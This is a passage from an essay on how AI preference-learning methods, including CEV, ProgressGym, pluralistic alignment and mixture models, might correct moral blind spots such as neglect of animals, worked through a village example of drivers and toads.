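Asking her which order she would trust leads to circularity. Her present self may have no view, and each of her idealized selves may approve of the order that produced it. We would then have to choose an idealization to find out which one to choose. Carlsmith also asks why her opinions about procedures should outrank her opinions about toads.

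Yudkowsky answers a similar question by proceeding in rounds. Asking what you would call wise if you were wiser is circular, so he instead asks what you would call wise if you knew more, then puts the same question to that better-informed self. Different starting points can still lead to different stable results, but he thinks any of them will do as long as the result is a good place to live. That is tolerable for humans if each result treats them well, but whether the toads survive may depend on which result is reached.

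Carlsmith's third complaint is that the view is too passive. It treats what people would value as something for them to discover, when some of it may be for them to decide. He would still consult imagined wiser selves as advisers, and then take responsibility for the choice. Yudkowsky shares some of this concern. He wanted CEV to give emergency help and leave open whatever humanity hasn't yet decided, and he warned that people who ask their volitions for moral answers would stop inventing their own. On this reading, idealization can bring a neglected being to people's notice while leaving them to decide what to do about it.

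### Would idealized people agree?

CEV depends on people's volitions coming together, at least on important questions. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect this. Many disagreements rest on different factual beliefs and would disappear if people knew more. Others come from bad reasoning or from impulses people would rather not have. He also thinks that kindness adds up while hatred cancels out. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, as may Indians and Pakistanis, but people like Gandhi who love everyone want similar things wherever they live.

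The argument works best for groups whose own members' preferences are counted. Palestinians' preferences count against those of Israelis who hate them, and vice versa. Farmed fish's preferences aren't counted, so they depend on the few people who care about them. Hardly anyone hates farmed fish, but very many people care a little about the price of salmon, and their preferences count against those of the few.

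There are also reasons to expect disagreement to persist. Street thinks that where a person ends up depends on the values she starts with. Arbital's editors, who support CEV, think it unlikely that all humans are fundamentally asking the same moral questions. Arguments changed some people's minds about a gambling puzzle that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, which suggests that reflection can move people in different directions. No experiment could settle the matter directly, since it would require comparing several copies of the same person after each had spent decades becoming better informed under controlled conditions.

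When people's volitions don't cohere, the machine is supposed to leave the matter alone. In the editors' example, people agree that they don't want to be poisoned but disagree about pizza toppings, so the machine should prevent poisoning and let everyone choose a topping. If people disagree about whether fish matter, the same rule lets everyone choose whether to eat them, which is neutral between the people but allows farms to keep killing fish.

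Agreement wouldn't prove a view right either, because people can share an error, as the drivers did. Facts and reflection would reduce the part of the error caused by bad driving lessons. But if another part comes from a tendency all humans have to feel little for cold, silent animals, idealized people could agree completely and still share that part of the error.

### Continuing the trend

One could also study how people's values have actually changed and continue the trend, instead of modelling imaginary improvements to people. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose this in *ProgressGym* as a remedy for moral blind spots. They call methods that learn from moral change over time *progress alignment*. They worry that chatbots trained on present-day preferences will reinforce those preferences in users and so lock them in.

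The simplest method draws a straight line. Show people from successive centuries the same question with the same two answers, and record +1 if they prefer the answer that condemns a practice and −1 if they prefer the one that accepts it. If $x_n$ is the record for the latest century, the prediction for the next is

$$\hat{x}_{n+1} = 2x_n - x_{n-1}$$

If people accepted the practice in the last century (−1) and condemn it in this one (+1), the prediction is +3. The researchers then count that preference three times when training the model, with a limit of five. A second method fits a curve through three centuries and extrapolates two centuries ahead.

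Now suppose that people accepted the practice in every century. The straight line gives $2(-1) - (-1) = -1$, and the curve also gives −1, so both predict no change. Extrapolation only extends changes that have already begun. During the abolition movement, it could have predicted where people's values were heading, but it can't detect a harm that no century has noticed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that new moral concepts, which seem to be a main force in moral progress, are much harder to learn from historical data.

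### Nine centuries of artificial humans

To test such methods on simulated people from the past, Qiu and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 on 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and speeches dated from 1221 to 2022. They made models for each century from the 13th to the 21st, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but used only the smaller ones in the tests. Each historical model answered 5,104 moral questions, and the researchers summarized its answers as scores on 19 dimensions, such as how readily it would deceive someone and how much weight it gives to loyalty.

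They then set three tasks for a model that learns from these artificial humans. The first is to keep up with the values of each century, and the second is to anticipate those of later centuries. In the third, the humans also learn from the model, and the researchers test whether its influence moves them closer to later values or further away. The researchers measured closeness by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of scores are in the same proportions.

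The table gives the best scores on the second task, out of 45. It compares two ways of training on preferences, RLHF and *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Method | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Match the current century | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Extend a straight line | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Extend a curve | 29.5 | 30.1 |

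Extrapolation helped with RLHF, but DPO without extrapolation, which simply matched present values, anticipated later values best. On the third task, extrapolation scored slightly higher than matching the current century, 39.0 against 38.6, but extrapolation with RLHF failed because the training destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions. The best score on the first task was 7.0 out of 8. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

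Even the high scores are hard to interpret, because cosine similarity between lists of positive numbers tends to be high. Someone with no leanings, who scores 0.5 on each of three dimensions, has a similarity of 0.84 to someone with strong leanings, who scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The historical models also hardly differed from each other on some groups of dimensions, including the one based on moral foundations such as care and loyalty. The researchers take this as a sign that some basic morality is stable. But they also say that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends, and they later trained a second set in the hope of doing better.

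Modern text also influenced the models. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval text, and the researchers used another modern language model to clean the old documents and translate them into modern English. When they asked the 13th-century model how God and the king are related, it answered partly like an encyclopedia, explaining what "many monarchies" believe. The collection is almost entirely in English, although it covers a time when much European writing was in Latin.

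The later TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B models improve on this part of the experiment. They were trained on old text from the start, so they should be much less influenced by the present, though they cover far fewer periods. Better stand-ins for past people would give a fairer test of whether anyone can predict moral change, but they wouldn't show whether the change was for the better.

### When a trend is progress

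Qiu and colleagues' second and third tasks give higher scores for resembling later centuries. This scoring presupposes that later values are better, although they describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress. If a society abolished slavery and then restored it, a record of +1 followed by −1 would give a prediction of −3, and a model that followed that prediction would earn credit for matching the next century's support for slavery.

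Arbital's editors reject having a machine predict what civilization will think in a thousand years, because the machine's own actions would affect the answer and people might by then have damaged their minds while trying to improve them. They propose counting a change as progress when it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding ourselves better. Drivers who change roads after reading about the toads would pass that test. Drivers who change only because the council closed the short road haven't changed their values, and neither have shoppers who gave up caged eggs only because their supermarket stopped selling them.

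Applying the test to history is harder. Abolition spread through arguments and the testimony of former slaves, but also through wars and economic interests, and a record of which view prevailed in each century doesn't distinguish these causes. Asymmetries would support the claim that a trend reflects reasons, for example if people who had heard both sides moved mostly in one direction, or if those who changed their minds rarely regretted it later. This evidence would be weaker where those who lost out couldn't testify, as with animals.

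Children's concern for animals narrows as they grow up, which illustrates the difficulty. Under the editors' test, this might count as progress, since adults know more and have had longer to reflect. But deciding whether growing up corrects children or teaches them to ignore animals requires judging which of the things they learn are good reasons to care less, and we can't get that judgement from the record of their changing answers.

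## Correcting neglect with data from dissenters

Idealization predicts what people would care about after more reflection, but some people may care already. A *dissenter* is someone whose conduct or judgements give weight to something that the majority neglects. If a few drivers already go the long way to spare the toads, a learner could learn the missing weight from them, without predicting what anyone would value after reflection. However, ordinary training removes nearly all of a minority's influence, and a learner that preserves it still has to distinguish dissenters who have noticed a real moral concern from those who are mistaken.

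### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose that 5% of the drivers give a dead toad a weight of 3 and the rest give it 0. On the toad road, which saves two minutes and kills two toads per trip, the dissenters take the shorter way on 1.8% of their trips and everyone else does so on 88.1%. The pooled share is

$$0.95 \times 0.881 + 0.05 \times 0.018 \approx 0.838$$

A learner that fits a single weight to this share gets 0.18. At that weight, two dead toads are as bad as 22 extra seconds of driving, so the learner takes the toad road every time and kills 2,000 toads per 1,000 trips. The drivers, including the dissenters, kill 1,675 toads over the same number of trips.

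The learner changes roads only if the weight exceeds 1. When it fits a single weight to the pooled trips, 44% of drivers must be dissenters for that to happen, as found earlier. A learner that estimates each driver's weight separately and then averages them needs just over a third, because the average is exactly 1 when a third of drivers have a weight of 3 and the rest have a weight of 0.

Pooling the trips also hides how strongly the dissenters feel. A driver who would go an hour out of her way to spare one toad avoids the short road on all her trips instead of 98% of them. If all the dissenters felt this strongly, the pooled share would barely move and the fitted weight would still be 0.18. The average of individual weights would rise to 3, and the learner would change roads, provided that some other road had tempted these drivers enough to show how much they care.

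Chatbot developers pool their annotators' choices in much the same way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the learner's data, such as who is choosing. They prove that standard training then ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an option wins. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions, and most of its customers are well off. These customers slightly prefer replies that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so replies that mention it lose most comparisons and the chatbot learns to leave it out. Poorer students then miss information that might have determined whether they could afford college.

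Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each option from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They don't think giving more weight to strong feelings is always better, and warn that a system that deferred to whoever felt most strongly might do serious harm.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes and trained a single reward model on both. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 70% of one group's choices and 67% of the other's. When the second group outnumbered the first by ten to one, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance. They also prove that the shared reward model must differ from a group's own reward by some minimum amount, which grows as the group gets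 smaller or its preferences more distinctive.

### Averaging moral votes

Averaging people's weights did better than pooling their choices on the toad road, but it still gives a minority less than its share. The best-known proposal of this kind uses data from the Moral Machine, a website where people judge dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2017) proposes inferring a set of weights for each of 1.3 million voters and then averaging them.

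Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this rule for a population of two groups, each of one mind. Think of a group's weights as an arrow of length 1. If the dilemmas vary evenly in every direction, the share on which two arrows disagree is proportional to the angle between them. Let the groups' arrows be $\varphi$ apart and let the minority be a fraction $\alpha$ of the population. The averaged arrow then lies at an angle

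$$\delta = \arctan\frac{\alpha \sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

from the majority's, and the minority gets its way in $\delta/\varphi$ of the disputed cases. A minority of 30% whose arrow is at a right angle to the majority's prevails in 26% of disputes. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, so that the groups want nearly opposite things, it prevails in 13%. A minority of 5% prevails in about 3% and 1%.

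These figures assume that everyone reports their weights honestly. If groups can misreport them, the majority can always find a report that cancels the minority's. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority wins every dispute whenever reporting settles into a stable pattern. Taking the median of each weight removes individuals' incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. If one randomly chosen person decides each case, the minority gets exactly its share and nobody has a reason to lie. Economists have called that method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance.

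### Finding the dissenters

The learner can't tell from pooled trips that dissenters exist, because a village in which everyone gives a toad a weight of 0.18 would also take the short road across the toads' path 83.8% of the time. It can distinguish the two villages if it knows which trips belong to the same driver. For a driver picked at random, the chance that two of her trips both take the short road is 70.2% (0.838 squared) in the uniform village and 73.7% in the divided one. The chance is higher in the divided village because someone who took the short road once is almost certainly one of the drivers who usually take it.

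Linking trips to drivers also distinguishes between two cases described earlier. If all drivers care but notice the toads one time in ten, the pooled share is the same as if one driver in ten cares and always notices. But the drivers' records look alike in the first case and fall into two kinds in the second.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the general result for ratings. Anonymous either-or choices reveal which reply people prefer overall, but repeated choices by the same annotator also reveal how much of the disagreement is lasting and how much is noise. They also consider annotators who would rather pick neither reply. A vegetarian comparing two chicken menus may object to both, but a form that makes her choose records only her preference between them. Letting annotators abstain recovers the information that she objects to both.

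A *mixture model* goes further and estimates what each group values. It assumes that the data come from several groups, each with its own reward function, and usually finds them by *expectation–maximization*:

1. Guess a weight for each group.
2. Assign each driver to the group whose weight makes her trips most probable.
3. Refit each group's weight to the drivers now in it, and return to step 2 until nobody changes group.

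On the toad road, this should put 95% of the drivers near a weight of 0 and 5% near 3. (Some versions assign a driver to several groups in proportion to the groups' probabilities.) *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, traces the combination with IRL to Babes and colleagues in 2011, whose method required knowing the number of groups beforehand. Choi and Kim removed that requirement a year later.

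The method depends on the groups being different enough. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) show in *LiMIIRL* that a good starting guess comes close to the best set of reward functions if the groups' behaviour differs enough. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) recovers the true groups in most settings on artificial data, but fails when noise dominates or when many groups have similar preferences. Three trips are enough to tell a driver with a weight of 3 from an indifferent one at least 96% of the time. It takes about 260 trips to do this as reliably for a driver with a weight of 0.3, who takes the toad road on 80% of trips, compared with 88% for an indifferent driver. Dissenters who care only a little are therefore easy to mistake for indifferent people, and so are annotators who rate only a few replies.

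### Which group to follow

A mixture model that recovers both groups gives a weight for each group and the groups' sizes. The trip data don't determine which weight the machine should use. The table compares several rules for setting the machine's weight in a village with 5% dissenters.

| Rule | Dissenters needed before the learner always avoids the toad road | Toads killed per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
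| Fit one weight to pooled trips | About 44% | 2,000 |
| Average the drivers' weights | Just over 33% | 2,000 |
| Take the median weight | Over 50% | 2,000 |
| Let a random driver decide each trip | 100% | 1,900 |
| Give each driver her own group's route | 100% | 1,900 |
| Judge each road by the opinion at the bottom 1% | Over 1% | 0 |
| Do the best for the worst-off group | Any | 0 |

(The route planner that counted villagers' concern about everyone's trips needed 67 people in 1,000. The learners in this table use only what each driver would give up on her own trips.)

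Personalization gives each driver her own route. This respects the dissenters, but they were already avoiding the toads. The majority's occasional lapses had spared some toads, and without those lapses the village kills more than before. Personalization suits disagreements about what is good for oneself, but it does little for a third party whom the majority harms.

The last rule in the table is Chakraborty and colleagues' *max-min* training. They fit a reward function $R_u$ for each group $u$ and look for the policy $\pi$ that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible:

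$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\; R_u(\pi)$$

In one test, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced long positive reviews, and max-min training produced short positive ones. Both groups could get what they wanted because each was indifferent to the other's preference. In a larger test with three pairs of groups, GPT-4 judged replies by each group's standard. By the minority's standard, max-min training beat the untrained model in 56 to 60% of comparisons, while single-reward training with a ten-to-one majority beat it in 45 to 46%. Max-min training also did slightly better by the majority's standard. The comparisons used only 50 prompts, and the annotators were simulated.

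On the toad road, max-min training sends everyone the long way, which takes each driver two minutes longer, however few the dissenters are. It responds just as strongly to a crank. Suppose one driver believes the long road is cursed and would give up ten minutes to avoid it. The max-min compromise between him and the dissenters is to take the toad road on 62.5% of trips, which kills 1,250 toads per 1,000 trips.

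Siththaranjan and colleagues developed the rule about the bottom 1%. Their method learns a spread of scores for each reply rather than a single score, and a wide spread marks a reply for which hidden context matters. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model who had judged what. The replies themselves accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores in the separate sets but 53% in the combined one, so the method detected the conflict. When they scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its spread, the better of their two models scored the harmful reply higher on 13% of trick prompts, compared with 25% for standard training, and lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. The rule would ignore a lone believer in the curse, but if 2% of the drivers believed in it, the rule would have everyone drive over the toads.

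*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that when a model learns an average and a spread, comparisons alone don't determine both. It proposes adding coarse labels such as good, normal or bad, which come from other reward models or a language model where people haven't supplied any. Those models may share the majority's neglect.

A third approach leaves the decision to whoever deploys the system. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a comment for toxicity. The operator specifies the jurors' characteristics, such as gender, race and politics, and the system samples matching annotators, predicts their ratings and returns a verdict. Sixteen moderators of online communities composed juries of 12. They gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their representation in the original data.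 The juries reversed about 14% of a standard classifier's decisions, especially on comments that divided the annotators. Gordon and colleagues accept that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They ask organizations to publish the make-up of their juries so that other people can object.

Other methods work against dissenters. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns from several experts and gives each a trust score. The score can be negative, so the choices of someone who reliably picks the worse option count in reverse. The algorithm relies on a dependable majority to establish which option is worse. That is sensible when the dissenter is a saboteur, but if the data came only from the toad road, the algorithm could give the dissenters negative scores and treat their detours as further evidence for the short road.

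### The state of the field in 2026

Researchers call the attempt to preserve disagreement *pluralistic alignment*. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works and separate three aims. A chatbot may present the range of views people hold, adopt a particular view on request, or give answers in the same proportions as a population does. If 5% of a population objects to factory farming, the first chatbot would mention the objection, the second would plan menus around it if asked, and the third would voice it in about one answer in twenty. None of the three aims requires deciding whether the 5% are right.

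According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers have not yet applied pluralistic methods to broadly available models. It adds that comparisons don't record why an annotator preferred a reply, how strongly, or whether she was thinking of herself or of the public good. The gap between Californians' egg purchases and their votes suggests that this last distinction can change people's answers.

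The data have improved, and the PRISM dataset now covers 1,500 people in 75 countries (summarized in *Hidden Consensus*, 2026). But people can't reveal a preference if none of the replies on offer expresses it, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among replies written to reflect different values, then put the same 60 everyday requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies in the usual way, the set included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Standard training methods could not learn such values even from PRISM.

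To get more varied replies, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four replies "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, although the request didn't mention tradition, and this worked better than collecting replies from all 21 models. They used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Annotators who compare dinner menus need similar variety, because if all four menus include chicken, their choices can't show how much moral weight they give a chicken. The method depends on the model already knowing of the missing value, though. Zhang and colleagues say that the models did know the missing values but didn't express them by default. A model may not know of a harm that few people have written about.

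*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a fixed moral floor rather than leaving such matters to any balance of preferences, and accepts that this floor "rules out a vast array of actual human preferences". A floor that protected toads would make the dissenters' data unnecessary, but including toads would need some other justification.

### Reformers and cranks

The moderators who composed juries for Gordon and colleagues had to decide whose voice deserved more weight. Seven mentioned relevant experience or knowledge, six a history of being marginalized, and four whether the sample comments targeted the group. These answers are a reasonable start on a general test of whether dissenters are well informed, consistent, disinterested, and among those harmed, and whether they have been right before. The obvious groups to try it on are the abolitionists and two movements that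 most people now think were wrong, the eugenicists and the Victorian opponents of smallpox vaccination.

The abolitionists were well informed about the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson travelled to Bristol and Liverpool to question sailors from slave ships, and Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement in 1789. But Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" and helped to found modern statistics, was also among the best-informed people of his time. How much dissenters know is weaker evidence than how other people behave once they learn the same things. If drivers who read the sign about the toads start to behave like the dissenters, the dissenters probably knew something that mattered.

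A learner can check a dissenter's consistency from their conduct. Toads hibernate, so a driver who avoids the short road for their sake should use it again in January, and should tolerate one dead toad more readily than 20. Someone who thinks the road is cursed will avoid it all year. The check exposes superstition and posturing, but not consistent errors like those of eugenicists, who applied their principles thoroughly.

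*Disinterest* and *being among those harmed* conflict if taken literally. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, had a direct personal interest in its abolition and was an excellent witness for that reason. A better version of the disinterest test is whether the dissenter gives something up. In the 1790s many British households stopped buying slave-grown sugar, and an IRL learner that watched their shopping would have inferred that they gave slavery some weight. But some opponents of vaccination would also pass this test, since they paid fines rather than comply.

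Asking whether the movement includes the people it affects separates the abolitionists from the eugenicists more clearly. Former slaves spoke for abolition, while few supporters of eugenics expected the state to sterilize them. This test doesn't settle the case of vaccination, where parents sincerely believed that the vaccine was injuring their own children. It also doesn't work for toads, which can't join a movement or object to one.

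A dissenter who has been right before can still be wrong. Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently of Darwin and denounced eugenics when many scientists supported it, but he also campaigned against smallpox vaccination. Track records are harder to judge on moral questions, because we usually count dissenters as right if later generations agreed with them, and those generations might be wrong.

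A rough calculation shows how much such tests could help a learner. Suppose that one moral dissenter in ten is right, and that 80% of reformers and 40% of cranks pass each test. Passing one test then doubles the odds that a dissenter is right. If the five tests are independent, someone who passes them all has odds of 32 to 9, or a 78% chance of being right. If all five mostly detect the same thing, such as a good education, the chance is only about 18%. These numbers are invented, and no one has a complete enough list of past dissenters to estimate the real ones, since people remember successful reformers and forget most cranks.

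It also matters what the dissenters are asking for. The toads' defenders ask other drivers for two minutes a trip, which is all the village loses if they are wrong. Eugenicists asked for the power to sterilize people, and American states used it on more than 60,000. A cautious designer could therefore act on weak evidence when a request is small and harmless, and demand much stronger evidence otherwise. But a request that seems modest can still do harm, as when opponents of vaccination asked only that the state leave them alone and unvaccinated people died of smallpox. Someone has to estimate the harm of being wrong, and the majority's estimate is likely to leave out the beings it neglects.

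### Learning from moral exemplars

Some proposals would have machines learn from the best people instead of a dissenting minority. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, start from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtue by practice and by watching those who have it. They suggest applying IRL to the conduct of a *moral exemplar*, so that a machine could learn to act on the exemplar's values. They mention Plutarch's writings, the Bible and reports about Muhammad as sources, and they would let each culture choose its exemplars, perhaps democratically.

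Berberich and Diepold recognize that such records are too small to train on and describe situations unlike ours. They propose a modern Plutarch that would record many volunteers acting in a standard set of situations. The volunteers wouldn't be moral saints, but Berberich and Diepold expect them to behave better than usual because they would know they were being recorded.

This would help with lapses. A driver who knows others are watching is more likely to let a pedestrian cross. But being watched gives her no reason to go round the toads unless she thinks the people watching care about them. Electing exemplars has the same weakness, because a society of slave owners would probably elect generous and courageous slave owners. Aristotle, who might well have won such an election, defended some slavery as natural. People would have to recognize a dissenter's merit before electing her, and by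 then they would already have begun to notice their blind spot.

### Children as dissenters

Children are a much larger group whose judgements differ from those of most adults. In the sinking-boats experiment, American children aged five to nine favoured humans over dogs and pigs far less than adults did. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* summarizes that study and one from the United Kingdom by McGuire, Palmer and Faber. In the UK study, children aged nine to eleven found eating animals less acceptable than adults did, were more likely to class farmed animals as pets than as food, and thought people should treat pigs better. Adults tend to call the ranking of species natural.

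Children only partly meet the tests for dissenters. They know less than adults about farming, nutrition and what a human death means to a family, but they have had less time to acquire a habit that needs defending. Adults readily ignore an animal's intelligence when they eat that animal, which looks like a bias that children partly escape. A learner can accept some of children's judgements and reject others. Most people would reject a child's preference for two dogs over one person, yet could still take seriously the child's view that a pig deserves better treatment.

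A designer who wanted to use this evidence would have to seek it out, because paid chatbot raters are adults. Children do little of the shopping, so sales data mostly reflect their parents' choices. Fitting a single weight to children and adults together would also dilute the children's concern, as it did the dissenting drivers'.

### Neglect without dissenters

Every method so far needs at least one dissenter in the data. If a fraction $s$ of people dissent and a developer recruits $n$ annotators at random, the chance of recruiting none is

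$$(1-s)^n$$

If one person in 100 dissents, a team of 40 annotators has a 67% chance of including no dissenter. If one person in 1,000 dissents, a dataset with 1,500 people still has a 22% chance of including none. Recruiting more people lowers these chances quickly, but a dissenter's data helps only if she judges a comparison where the answer depends on her concern.

Recruitment can also exclude dissenters systematically. In a slave society, the slaves would have supplied abundant evidence against giving their interests zero weight, but a developer who recruited only citizens would have missed it. Little survives even from free critics of slavery. Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery contrary to nature, but he doesn't name them, and their arguments survive mainly because he argued against them. A model trained on the surviving texts would learn his position in detail but find only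 a sentence or two about theirs.

Some harms may have no dissenters to recruit. If no one alive has thought of a harm, every annotator gives it zero weight, and their disagreements about other things contain no information about it. A mixture model fitted to their choices might separate them into a dozen groups that all neglect the same victims.

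## Correcting neglect by moral reasoning

People's choices don't reflect a harm that nobody has noticed, but the harm may still violate principles they already hold. Someone who thinks it is wrong to cause pain for a trivial gain holds a principle that covers salmon, even if they have never thought about salmon. A learner that recovered this principle as well as the person's buying habits could apply it to salmon. However, its premises would still come from the same people who neglect salmon, and its users might reject the conclusion.

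### The argument from species overlap

The best-known argument of this kind is about animals. Philosophers such as Peter Singer and Tom Regan argue by analogy from infants and disabled people, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics*, and a version of the argument goes back to Porphyry in the third century. The argument runs as follows.

1. People who give a pig's interests no direct weight justify this by something the pig lacks, such as language, reasoning or the ability to take on duties.
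2. Some humans, including infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, lack it too.
3. Those humans' interests count directly.
4. So a being's interests can count directly even if it lacks these abilities.
5. Whatever makes those humans' interests count, such as the ability to suffer, pigs have as well.
6. So pigs' interests count directly.

Steps 1 to 4 only remove a reason for ignoring pigs. Someone could accept these steps and still think that infants count for a reason that doesn't apply to pigs, so the argument needs step 5. Even the whole argument doesn't establish that a pig counts as much as a child.

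One objection is that people exclude pigs because of relationships, not abilities, since infants are somebody's children and pigs aren't. Horta (2014), in *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap*, replies that the argument covers relationships too. Faunalytics' summary of his paper, *Species Overlap*, lists emotional bonds and power relations among the criteria that some humans fail to meet. An unwanted newborn has no such bonds, yet almost everyone thinks her pain matters.

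Another objection is that being human is itself what matters. The philosopher Christopher Grau points out that any ability proposed instead, such as rationality, also needs a justification, and that people may value it partly because most humans have it. Logic alone can't refute the objection, but a slave owner could have made the same claim about being a citizen. People have also disagreed about who is fully human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* reports the view that racism is a way of dehumanizing Black people.

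Tibor Machan appeals to what is normal for a species, arguing that a human who can't reason still belongs to a kind that usually can, just as a broken chair is still a chair. James Rachels replies that if a chimpanzee somehow learned to read and write, it would be strange to keep it out of university because other chimpanzees can't. Machan's view is more plausible for rights that protect people's choices than for pain, because a toothache seems just as bad for someone who will never reason, whatever is normal for her species.

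Peter Carruthers rejects the conclusion on the basis of contractualism, the theory that moral rules are those rational people would agree to live by. He thinks rational people would agree to protect all humans, partly because drawing a line between humans would invite abuse. His theory protects infants, but for a reason that has little to do with the infants themselves. *The Argument from Species Overlap*, a Virginia Tech thesis, concludes that the argument still holds despite his reply.

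### Two ways to become consistent

Logical consistency doesn't guarantee concern for the infants either. Someone who believes that only beings who can reason matter, and notices that infants can't, can become consistent by caring less about infants. Some eugenicists drew a similar conclusion about disabled people.

John Rawls named the usual way of settling such conflicts *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever she is less sure of until the two agree. Most people are much surer that infants matter than that pigs don't, so they should revise their view of pigs.

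A machine could do the same calculation. Suppose it explains people's concern for a being with two numbers, $s$ for being able to suffer and $r$ for being able to reason. People give an adult a weight of 1, an infant 1 and a pig 0. Assume that infants and pigs can suffer but can't reason in the relevant sense. The machine can't then fit both judgements, because the two have the same features. If people hold the judgement about infants with firmness $h$ and the one about pigs with firmness $p$, the machine can choose the $s$ that minimizes

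$$h(1-s)^2 + p(0-s)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = \frac{h}{h+p}$$

It sets $r$ to $1-s$, so an adult still gets 1. If people are nine times as sure about infants as about pigs, both get 0.9. If people are equally sure of both, both get 0.5, and the machine has halved the value it gives infants in order to be consistent.

The result therefore depends heavily on how the machine measures firmness. A learner that counted how often people act on each judgement would record them buying pork every day but making few choices that depend on the interests of a disabled stranger. If it set the ratio at one to nine, infants and pigs would both get 0.1.

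The list of features matters as much. If the designer adds "is human" as a third feature, the machine can fit everything by giving that feature a weight of 1 and the others 0. This leaves no inconsistency, and pigs get no moral weight.

### A model of moral learning

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a fuller model of this process to explain how children acquire moral values and how those values change over generations. In the model, a person $i$ cares about her own welfare $R_i$ and other people's:

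$$U_i = (1-\gamma_i)R_i + \gamma_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}R_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_{p} w_i^p f^p(i,j)$$

Here $\gamma_i$ sets how much she cares about others in general, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight she gives to person $j$. One part of that weight is a sum over her moral principles, such as favouring kin, favouring her own group, returning favours, or valuing all people. In the sum, $f^p(i,j)$ is 1 if principle $p$ applies to her relationship with $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i^p$ is the principle's weight. The other part, $\phi_{ij}$, is any personal attachment that her principles don't explain.

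If her weights are 0.6 for kin, 0.3 for her group and 0.1 for all people, her sister gets a total weight of 1.0, a neighbour 0.4 and a foreigner 0.1. She doesn't need a separate opinion about each of them, and she can apply the same weights to someone she has never met.

A learner infers these weights from people's choices using the noisy-choice rule. It also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so what it learns about one member helps it infer the weights of the others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people in two groups and let a learner watch up to 2,000 decisions, most of them by its own kin and group. It soon worked out the values of its kin and group but stayed uncertain about the other group's.

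The learner then has to choose values of its own. One way, which they call *external alignment*, is to move its weights towards those of the people it values, starting with a caregiver. This reliably passes on values, including any neglect. Moral exemplars such as Martin Luther King can spread new values this way, and so can demagogues. But the learner always ends up with a mixture of values that people in the society already hold.

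The other way, *internal alignment*, can produce values that nobody holds yet. The learner compares how much it cares about each person with how much its principles tell it to, and adjusts the principles to close the gap. It picks the new weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_i\Big[\alpha_{Li} - \sum_p w^p f^p(L,i)\Big]^2$$

where $\alpha_{Li}$ is how much the learner $L$ currently cares about person $i$, attachments included. In one of their examples, a homophobic father discovers that his child is gay. His principles tell him to care less than he does, so he may give less weight to that group boundary and more to valuing people in general, which also changes how he regards gay people he has never met.

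### What the simulations found

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues started with a society that cared mostly about kin and its own group, and let some of its members form one new attachment per generation. When people formed attachments at random, about half of the attachments crossed the group boundary. When 5% of people formed an attachment each generation, values hardly changed. At 15%, the society came to favour impartial principles completely, but only after many generations. At 25%, impartial principles dominated after three generations.

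When people mostly became attached to those they already met, change was far slower. Even at a rate of 25%, impartial principles took about ten generations to overtake the narrow ones. Without internal alignment, attachments had almost no effect, whatever the rate.

The process can also narrow a learner's principles, as it did in response to hatred of one member of another group. Affection within one's own group did not undo impartial values once a society had them, because valuing everyone already includes valuing one's own group.

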